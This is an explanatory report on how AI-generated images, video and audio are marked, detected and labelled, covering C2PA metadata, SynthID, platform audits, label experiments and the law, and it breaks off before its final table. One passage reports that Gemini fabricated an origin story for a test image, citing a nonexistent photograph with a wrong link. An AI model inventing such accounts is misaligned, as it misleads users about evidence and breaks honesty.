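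Anyone who receives the picture can open it in a program called a validator. The validator uses the certificate to test the signature and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The signature fails if someone has edited the facts, and the hashes differ if someone has edited the picture.

A manifest can hold much more detail than a watermark, including a history of edits made in different programs. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so. The standard can therefore support a claim that a photograph is real, as well as label a picture as synthetic.

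But the record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, downloading, resizing or changing the format of a file can remove or break the record. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so it contains none of the original metadata. Many people lose the record by accident, and anyone can easily remove it on purpose.

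If the manifest is missing, the validator has nothing to check. If an old manifest is still attached to an altered picture, the validator can report that the picture has changed since it was signed, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone compressed the file or added an object to the scene.

### Can people forge a signed record?

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It concludes that the cryptography is sound but the standard uses it badly.

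Signing keys can be stolen or misused. Nikon revoked the Z6 III camera's certificate in November 2025 after a researcher showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, because the standard does not require validators to check for it.

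The signature also leaves some parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photograph's location in an unprotected area so people can remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that someone could replace the timestamp that records when a file was signed.

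Genuine records can also fail verification. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for longer than that, 22 months.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The failures matter most when someone has a strong reason to forge a record, as in a court case, and much less when a teacher wants to know whether a pupil's picture came straight from ChatGPT. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures.

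Young and colleagues are more optimistic, perhaps partly because Microsoft helped to found C2PA. They argue that a manifest can support high confidence if a secure system created and signed it. But they agree that an ordinary offline camera cannot meet that condition without special hardware that protects its key. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, introduced certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is. It also adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions, but they report that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

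### The missing metadata in Sora 2 videos

A developer also has to attach the metadata. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it said that all Sora videos embedded C2PA metadata. An outside tester downloaded videos from the Sora website and checked them with the official validator and a second C2PA program. Only the videos without a visible watermark had the metadata, and only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could download those.

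The test covered one way of downloading videos, on a Windows computer, so it can't show what OpenAI did elsewhere or later. It is still good evidence against a claim about "all" videos, since a few exceptions would disprove it. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The tester thought the practical danger was small, because most of the affected videos had a visible mark and metadata is easy to remove. But the inaccurate claim could still have misled an investigator into taking the missing metadata in an untouched download as a sign that the video came from somewhere else.

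### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to PPC Land. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the image version works.

Google's watermarking tool uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a mark to a finished picture by changing its pixels very slightly. The detector gives a picture a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

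The engineers train the two networks together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture and a program alters it in an everyday way, for example by cropping or compressing it. The detector then has to distinguish it from an altered picture with no mark. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the errors, so the encoder gets better at making marks that survive and the detector gets better at finding them. In simplified form, the aim is to minimise the average of

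L(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + L(g(τ(x)), unmarked), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, f is the encoder, τ is a random alteration and g is the detector. L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The function d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept.

Without that limit, the encoder could write "AI" in large letters across every picture, and the detector would seldom miss it. A strict limit keeps the mark invisible but makes it easier to damage. The mark can also carry a message, such as a code for the company or model that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits. A longer message is harder to recover after someone edits the picture.

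Metadata and watermarks can work together. A watermark can hold a reference number for a manifest that the developer has stored. If a website removes the manifest but leaves the image otherwise unchanged, a validator can use the number to retrieve the manifest and confirm that the hash matches. Young and colleagues count this as a high-confidence result. After a screenshot, the validator may still retrieve the manifest, but the hash won't match, so it can report only that someone has modified the image.

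### Missed marks and false alarms

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn the detector's score into a yes or no. One way is to run the detector on 10,000 unmarked pictures and set the threshold so that only the ten highest scores pass it. That gives a false alarm rate of 0.1% on those pictures. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more marks.

The developer can also set two thresholds and give no verdict on scores between them. Gowal and colleagues point out that this lets a developer limit both kinds of error at once, but leaves some pictures undecided.

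A false alarm rate measured on one collection of images may not hold for others. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three image watermarks from published research: Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and VideoSeal. Each uses a secret key that determines the mark's pattern. The researchers tried 1,000 keys per watermark on eight collections of unmarked images, with a target false alarm rate of 1%.

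Averaged over all the keys, the false alarm rates were below 1%. But a company normally uses one key for everything, so its own rate depends on that key and may be higher than the average. On the worst collection of pictures for each watermark, between 4% and 12% of keys had a false alarm rate above 1.5%.

Setting a separate threshold for each key solved the problem for pictures like those used to set it, but often made the problem worse for other kinds. When Dao and colleagues set the thresholds on everyday photographs and then tested collections such as chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages, the share of keys above 1.5% rose to as much as 40% for Tree-Ring, 26% for Stable Signature and 12% for VideoSeal.

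They recommend a much stricter threshold. For a target of 1%, the detector should flag a picture only if the average false alarm rate over all possible keys is at most

(1%)² ÷ 4 = 0.0025%.

If the false-alarm rate averages no more than 0.0025% across keys, at most 0.5% of keys can be bad (have a rate above 0.5%), because a larger share would push the average over that limit. The chance of picking a bad key and the chance of a false alarm from a good one then add up to at most 1%. In the tests, this threshold eliminated every bad key, and the three detectors still found at least 99.9% of marked images.

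That remedy requires a watermark whose false alarm rate can be calculated without sample pictures. Gowal and colleagues describe using sample pictures to set SynthID's threshold, so the remedy would not work for SynthID as they describe it. Dao and colleagues tested a text version of SynthID, but not the image version. With its threshold set on ordinary web pages, it wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked computer code on average. That result can't be applied to pictures, but it is a good reason to ask which kinds of picture Google used before trusting that a very low published false alarm rate holds for, say, medical scans.

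### How well marks survive ordinary use

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday change, first at random strengths and then at the strongest setting for each. They set the detection threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest changes. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, an open watermark from Meta that had the best overall results among the other systems tested.

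| Type of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, strongest | WAM, random strength | WAM, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 81.29% | 84.00% |
| Added noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Shape and position, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Several changes at once | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

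Out of a million marked pictures, the detector would miss 200 at the overall rate for random changes and about 19,400 at the rate for the strongest combinations of changes.

These results are excellent, but Google's researchers were testing Google's own product. They chose the 30 changes and had designed SynthID to withstand this sort of everyday editing, which may have given it an advantage over systems designed for other changes. They tested SynthID-O, the version for partners, so the figures may not exactly match those for the version in Google's own products.

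The test also used photographs, which are easier to mark than some other images. A picture with large plain areas has few places to hide a signal. Young and colleagues say that robust techniques are lacking for pure black-and-white images, and Gowal and colleagues suggest that a developer may choose not to mark nearly uniform images. A fake government memo is more like these images than a photograph is, so a detector might do worse on forged documents than the table suggests.

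A developer can mark sound and video while the model is still generating them, whereas a picture has to be finished first. But sound and video are also easier to mix with other material. If someone put ten seconds of generated video into a genuine half-hour documentary, the detector would have to find a mark in a small part of the file. Gowal and colleagues list such partial marks as a problem for future work. Their detection rates cover only images, so the 99.98% figure doesn't measure how reliably SynthID identifies a cloned voice.

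### Deliberate removal and forgery

Trying to destroy a picture's watermark is very different from ordinary editing, such as cropping the picture to fit a web page. In *MarkNull* (2026), the strongest attacks defeated Google's image watermark on a set of 20 pictures, but a weaker attack failed. That sample is too small to give a precise success rate, but it shows that the watermark can be removed.

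Other watermarks have the same weakness. Young and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed image and speech watermarks almost every time, with little loss of quality. Young and colleagues expect that skilled attackers, such as governments, could defeat metadata, watermarks and searches of past outputs. Google's researchers consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive.

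The high detection rates therefore apply to files from people who don't try to hide that they used AI, or don't know how. There are still a great many of these files. For example, a teenager who makes a fake picture of a teacher and forwards it to friends may never think about the watermark.

Watermarks can be forged as well as removed. If someone put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe, the politician could use the detector's result to dismiss the evidence. Young and colleagues say that moving a mark from one picture to another is difficult but not impossible, particularly with AI. Gowal and colleagues try to prevent this by making each mark depend on its picture, so that it should not work on another. Published success rates are much scarcer for forgery than for removal, so it is hard to judge how well this defence works.

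A real photograph can end up with an AI watermark even if nobody forges one. If a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a lamp-post from a street scene, the edited file may carry a watermark. A detector would correctly flag the picture as edited by AI, but a viewer might conclude that the whole scene was invented. Young and colleagues recommend showing people which part of a picture has changed.

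### Searching past outputs

A developer can also check whether its system made a suspicious file. For each output, it stores a fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks or the recording sounds. To check a file, it calculates the file's fingerprint and searches for similar ones among those it has stored. Unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest, this fingerprint changes little when someone compresses the file or makes a small edit.

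*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* explains that a match can lead to an account if the company has also kept a record of who made each output. That could help identify the man who made a fake nude of his colleague, whereas a watermark might reveal only which company's tool he used. The same records create a privacy risk, because the company has to keep information about other customers' harmless outputs.

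Outsiders usually can't run such a search. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, for example, it described its tools for assessing whether an image came from its products as internal. A victim would have to persuade the company to investigate, and the company may be in another country. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to such evidence but keeping it out of public tools because it is too uncertain.

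False matches become more common as the database grows. Suppose the chance that two unrelated pictures have matching fingerprints is one in a billion. Comparing a photograph with the 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI's tools each week would produce about four false matches on average. Comparing it with a year's images would produce about 200. Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time. This would reduce false matches and storage costs, but it would make older pictures untraceable.

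A person can reject most false matches by looking at the pictures. This is practical for a murder threat or a blackmail case, but not for every image on a social network. A search can also fail if the generated picture is part of a larger image, because the method compares whole files. The search finds nothing if the picture came from another company's system or from an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

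The developer can also search its database to guard against forged watermarks. If a picture carries the company's mark but the database contains nothing similar, the mark may be a forgery. This works only for pictures recent enough that the database would contain them if the mark were genuine.

### The public SynthID detector

For years, most people had no way to check for a SynthID mark. In May 2025, Google began offering a detector to a limited group of testers and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list (Google, *SynthID Detector*). It added a checker to its Gemini chatbot later that year. On 7 October 2026, it opened the detector to everyone through a website. Kohli (2026) describes the site as a way to identify content from Google and its industry partners (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

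The website accepts images, video and audio. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), it covers tools from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google had also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as an adopter of SynthID in May, but the website did not cover ElevenLabs at launch. A negative result therefore can't yet rule out that a voice came from ElevenLabs.

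Users have to sign in to SynthID Detector with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, and it bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The ban hinders researchers who want to check thousands of posts. But attackers can use a public detector to check whether they have removed a mark, and limiting the number of queries makes it harder for them to learn by trial and error.

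In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested the tools for the technology site Gizmodo. He used Gemini to make a fake photograph of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. When he uploaded the image to the Gemini chatbot, it was correctly identified as generated or edited with AI. But the chatbot's reply also described it as a real photograph of the two men from March 2024 with Grimace added. Novak could not find that photograph, and the link in the reply led to a different picture.

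This mistake came from the chatbot, not the watermark. A watermark can show that an AI tool has processed a picture, but not how the picture came about, and Gemini seems to have fabricated that account.

Novak also made a version with Grok, whose developer does not use SynthID, and uploaded it to the new website. The site found no watermark and displayed a message that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a partner's AI tool, but that another organisation's tool might have made it. The message was accurate, but Novak worries that many people will see no watermark and assume the picture is real.

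OpenAI has had its own public checker since May 2026, which looks for both C2PA metadata and SynthID. It checked only images at first and added audio in July. If it finds neither signal, it gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's tools made the file, which is less satisfying than a verdict of "unlikely" but harder to misread.

### What a positive or negative result means

The meaning of a detector's result depends on the detector's accuracy, how many files are AI-made, and how many of those carry a mark. Suppose an editor receives 100,000 files, of which 30% are AI-made, and 60% of the AI-made files carry a mark. The detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of the files without one.

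There are 30,000 AI-made files, of which 18,000 carry a mark. The detector finds 17,100 of those. It also gives false alarms for 82 of the 82,000 unmarked files, 12 of them AI-made and 70 genuine. The chance that a file with a positive result is AI-made is therefore

17,112 ÷ 17,182 ≈ 99.6%.

The other 82,818 files get a negative result. They include the 900 marked files that the detector missed and 11,988 AI-made files that had no mark to find. The chance that a file with a negative result is AI-made is

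12,888 ÷ 82,818 ≈ 16%.

A positive result raises the chance that a file is synthetic from 30% to more than 99%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 16%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of AI after a positive result | Chance of AI after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 15.6% |
| The detector finds every mark | 99.6% | 14.6% |
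| 95% of AI-made files carry a mark | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| Only 5% of AI-made files carry a mark | 95.4% | 29.0% |
| The false alarm rate is 5% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| Only 1% of files are AI-made | 85.2% | 0.4% |

Perfecting the detector would hardly make a negative result more reliable, because most of the synthetic files it passes never had a mark. Persuading more developers to use a mark that the detector can read would help far more. False alarms are the main threat to the reliability of a positive result, so the findings of Dao and colleagues matter to anyone who could lose a job or a court case because of a false alarm. A positive result is also less reliable when synthetic files are rare, as they might be in a trusted photographer's archive.

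The example also shows how the SynthID website could be right about Novak's second picture and still mislead people. If the marked files are the ones made by Google's partners, then partners made only 900 of the 82,818 files that test negative, or about 1%, and "unlikely" is a fair word for that chance. But the chance that some AI tool made a file that tests negative is still 16%.

At present, genuine pictures normally lack C2PA metadata, because most cameras don't add it and many websites remove it. Missing provenance would be more suspicious if nearly every file made by honest people had it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would require people to attach provenance to real photographs as well as synthetic ones, and websites to preserve it.

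A missing mark is weakest as evidence in the cases that worry people most. Someone planning to deceive voters can choose a generator that adds no mark, or try to remove the mark from one that does. If only 5% of the fakes made by such people carry a mark, a negative result lowers the editor's estimate of the chance that an item is AI-generated only from 30% to 29%.

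## Do labels and provenance marks reach people and change what they do?

People scrolling through a social network don't learn anything from a watermark or signed record unless the network shows them a label. Suppose a man uses Gemini to make a realistic picture of a flooded town and posts it on Instagram. Gemini adds C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark to the picture. For a viewer to learn that AI made it, at least one of these marks has to survive until Instagram checks the file, Instagram has to recognise the mark and add a label, the label has to appear where people can see it, and the viewer has to notice it. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, about 41% of viewers would learn that AI made the picture (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). They would still have to believe the label and change their minds about the flood.

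### How often platforms label AI-made files

In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube with 516 posts of AI-made files. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label files from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only files made with the tool in its own app. The Washington Post posted a single Sora video on eight platforms that year. Only YouTube told viewers that AI had made it, in a notice that was hard to find, according to PodcastVideos.

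Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, in March 2026, of more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it.

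In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators that September. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten tools, posted them on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table's last column gives the share of AI labels that people could see without opening the post's description, and comes from a separate collection of 10,722 public posts.

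| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible at once |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |

Multiplying Instagram's rates in the two columns suggests that only about half of AI-made files there would get a label viewers could see without clicking (0.82 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49). This estimate is rough because the rates come from different posts. The upload test also used only 17 files, so X's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

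Even so, Instagram had almost certainly improved since March. In September, it labelled all five test files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. That would be very unlikely if it still labelled 14% of such files.

Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, so missing marks were not the main cause of the remaining failures. TikTok and YouTube both say they check for C2PA metadata, yet neither labelled the files from OpenAI, which attaches it. TikTok labelled a video from Adobe's generator but not an image from the same company. Some platforms also check different metadata fields. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for news photographs, explains that Meta AI records a picture's origin in a field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

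These were easy cases, because the researchers uploaded the files exactly as the generators had produced them. Many people download a picture from one network and post it on another. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the metadata. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the file. A platform that looks only for metadata would therefore miss many pictures downloaded from other platforms.

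### Deepfakes already in circulation

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of the public posts by hand because test uploads can't show how platforms treat files that people have edited, stripped of their marks or made with a generator that adds none. They found 400 by searching for subjects such as floods, war and Donald Trump, and 100 by searching for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They counted a post as a deepfake if it was realistic, showed something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear genuine to some viewers.

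The 400 posts on risky subjects included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label from the platform or the person who posted them. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 48%, but that whole range is well below the 61% in the upload test. Half of the deepfakes with a view count had more than 160,000 views. Labels were more common on deepfakes that the researchers found through AI-related terms, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" under a video are also more willing to label it.

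The researchers called a post AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts had an AI label although the researchers found no clear signs. The 33% therefore applies to fakes that a careful person can recognise, which are the ones viewers least need labelled.

A platform could catch more AI-generated content by analysing the picture itself, as YouTube has done since May 2026. The share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded that summer. This approach will sometimes mistakenly label a real video, so YouTube lets creators remove labels that came from its detector, but not those that came from a more reliable signal.

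### Does a label change what people believe?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed news posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States and asked whether each claim was true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated images or real photographs. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

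When a false claim came with an AI image, labeling the image increased how often people rejected the claim from 82.1% to 84.9%.

Labels also made some judgements worse. People who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. They seem to have used the label to judge the claim, although it described only the picture. The third group did the same, even though some of its labels were wrong.

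To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, which corresponds to about 59% and 58% correct answers for someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false". Overall, the labels did little harm, but they didn't help people judge the news more accurately.

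Studies of written material have found even less effect on opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested 1,601 Americans and reached the conclusion in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,861 British adults in which a label made people think an article was less accurate but did not reduce support for the policy it discussed. One reason may be that an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it. The results for text are therefore a poor guide to how labels affect pictures.

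The Debrief reports an experiment in which more than 400 people read science posts on social media. An AI label made misinformation more credible to them and correct information less credible. The result for correct information agrees with Höltervennhoff and colleagues, but the result for misinformation contradicts them. The difference could come from the subject or from the use of text instead of images.

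A label's wording also changes its effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research comparing labels that describe how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but just saying that AI was involved did little to change people's intention to engage with them. The warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing. However, they are harder to apply, because somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, while software can read a file's metadata and add "AI-generated" automatically.

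### Influence that survives a warning

Knowing that a video is fake does not always stop it from affecting people's judgement. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Before watching, some people read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", some read only that deepfakes exist, and some got no warning. A control group saw a version with background noise over the incriminating words.

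The table gives results from the second of their three experiments, which had 275 participants. It shows the share of people who thought the official was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group. Participants also rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect ((2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29)). This percentage is imprecise because each group had fewer than 50 people.

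Some people didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake. Of these, 28 still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with a different story and a fully AI-generated video, gave similar results.

One reasonable objection to these experiments is that the official was fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story. If they did, knowing it was fake would have given them little reason to think him innocent. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

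*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness blaming a politician. A warning made viewers less likely to think the politician was guilty, but they still suspected him more than people who had not seen the video did. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second, excluding variation due to the other factors the researchers changed.

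In the second experiment, some participants also heard in an introduction that the witness had fraud convictions. The introduction and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect. This case was also fictional, but the video was a separate accusation that participants could have ignored, so it is somewhat harder to explain the result as participants following a story.

All of these warnings were much more prominent than a typical label. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiments had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began. On a phone, people may scroll past a small label without reading it, so the effect in ordinary use is probably weaker. None of these experiments measured how often people notice such a label.

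### Trust in unlabelled fakes and doubt about real recordings

If people learn to expect labels on AI-made pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect for false claims with real photographs, and the same could happen with unlabelled AI images.

Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled fakes could cancel out the benefit of labels. Suppose labels reach a third of fakes, as they did in the sample of risky posts, and reduce belief in those fakes by 2.8 percentage points. If belief in the other two-thirds rose by 1.4 points, average belief in fakes would not change. Labelling more fakes would increase the benefit and leave fewer unlabelled ones to gain credibility.

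The opposite danger is that people stop trusting real recordings. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that the video is a deepfake, and voters are more likely to believe him if they know how good deepfakes have become. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend.

Clark and Lewandowsky provide some evidence that politicians could escape blame by calling a real video fake. When they falsely described a real video of an official as a deepfake, the share of people who used it to find him guilty fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A general warning also reduced his guilt ratings, even though it did not make people significantly more likely to call the video fake. In their third experiment, however, a false warning on a real video had no statistically significant effect. The evidence is also indirect because the warnings seemed to come from a social media platform, and voters may be less willing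 to accept the same claim from a politician defending himself.

In other research, general warnings have made people doubt videos indiscriminately. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out only the one fake, and nearly half accused more than one video. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether, which seems right because such warnings add suspicion without identifying which videos are fake. A wrong label on a particular recording can do more damage, so a platform should require stronger evidence to label footage of a war crime than to label a picture of a cat.

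### A label does not undo the injury of a sexual image

Everything so far concerns deception. A label does not undo the injury that a fake nude picture does to the woman it shows.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, describes such images as sexual violence and lists damage to dignity, privacy and mental health. It therefore bans supplying AI systems intended to make these images, instead of requiring a label on them. It also bans supplying systems that can foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

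### Google makes its visible watermark optional

Gemini put a small logo on the pictures it made until August 2026, when Google began letting users turn off the visible mark on images, videos and music, except in countries such as China where the law requires one. The invisible SynthID mark remains, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* reports that Google gave no specific reason, though Josh Woodward, who announced the change, called it a "papercut fixed", meaning a minor annoyance removed.

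There is a good case for the change. A logo spoils an illustration for a school presentation or a birthday card, and the artists who tested Sora made a similar complaint. A logo is also weak protection against deliberate deception, because anyone can crop it out, and many viewers may not know what it means. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 31 of 141 posts with AI-generated or computer-rendered content carried some visible sign of it, and in 14 of these the only visible sign was Gemini's small logo. Most of the 31 also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption, so only 6 of the 141 posts (about 4%) had the visible sign alone.

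The counterargument is that viewers can see a visible mark even if the platform has removed the metadata, failed to add a label or never checked the file. This matters most outside the large social networks. When someone forwards a fake picture of a flood to a family chat, there may be no label, and few relatives will upload the picture to a detector. A logo would warn at least some of them. The fake election pictures that the Brennan Center made with Gemini in October had no visible mark.

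The change probably does little harm on platforms that reliably detect Google's invisible mark, as all four in the September test seemed to do with Gemini's files. It does more harm in private messages, mainly through people who share fakes carelessly, since those who want to deceive could already remove the logo. Google could reduce the harm by keeping the logo on realistic pictures of news events and letting users remove it from everything else.

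### What the law requires in the EU, California and China

The three sets of rules differ most in what they ask of social media platforms.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark the file | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | Providers of AI generation services |
| Who must tell viewers | Organisations and professionals that use AI to make deepfakes | Large platforms, from January 2027 | AI providers, platforms and users who post AI content |
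| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, for each day it continues | Set by other Chinese laws |

**European Union.** Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that computers can read. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. An amending regulation gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply.

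Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, and the four-month delay did not cover this duty. If a campaign group makes a realistic fake video of a minister with Gemini, Google must put a machine-readable mark in the file and the group must tell viewers that the video is artificial. But people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption could cover a large share of the people who post AI content on social media.

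The platform that shows the video has a vaguer responsibility under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to reduce serious risks to elections, public security and people's rights. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so but does not require them, so a platform that labels few deepfakes is not automatically breaking the law.

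A code of practice gives companies more detailed advice on marking and labelling. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) says that the final version came out on 10 June and that signing is voluntary. If the Commission and the EU's AI Board judge the code adequate, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with Article 50, and regulators will concentrate on whether those companies follow it. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

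National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office. The Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside very large platforms. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order changes. According to ComplianceHub, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are largely untested because the last deadline for marking passed only in December 2026.

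California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in each file, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free tool that checks whether their system made a file. Google's decision to make its logo optional fits this approach, because the user decides whether the visible mark appears.

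An amendment, AB 853, extends the law to large social networks, messaging services and search engines from 1 January 2027. They will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. The ban on removal addresses the metadata loss that Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they downloaded their posts. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for the penalties.

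China's labelling rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, have applied since 1 September 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata and add a visible or audible one to content that could confuse the public. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first make the user responsible for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

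Chinese rules require platforms to check what people upload. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI content. These three levels of certainty are more informative than a single label, but viewers have to understand the difference. The rules also forbid people from maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

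The Chinese rules set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a marketing company's guide, reports that the regulator warned three ByteDance AI services in April 2026 over missing labels and ordered them to fix the problem. This is evidence of some enforcement, but the audits by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues did not cover platforms inside China, so they can't show whether China's stricter requirements lead to more labels.

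## How can these safeguards be combined?

No single safeguard works against every harm. A law that makes platforms remove images, for example, can't help a father who is on the phone to a cloned voice. The table shows what each safeguard can do about four harms.

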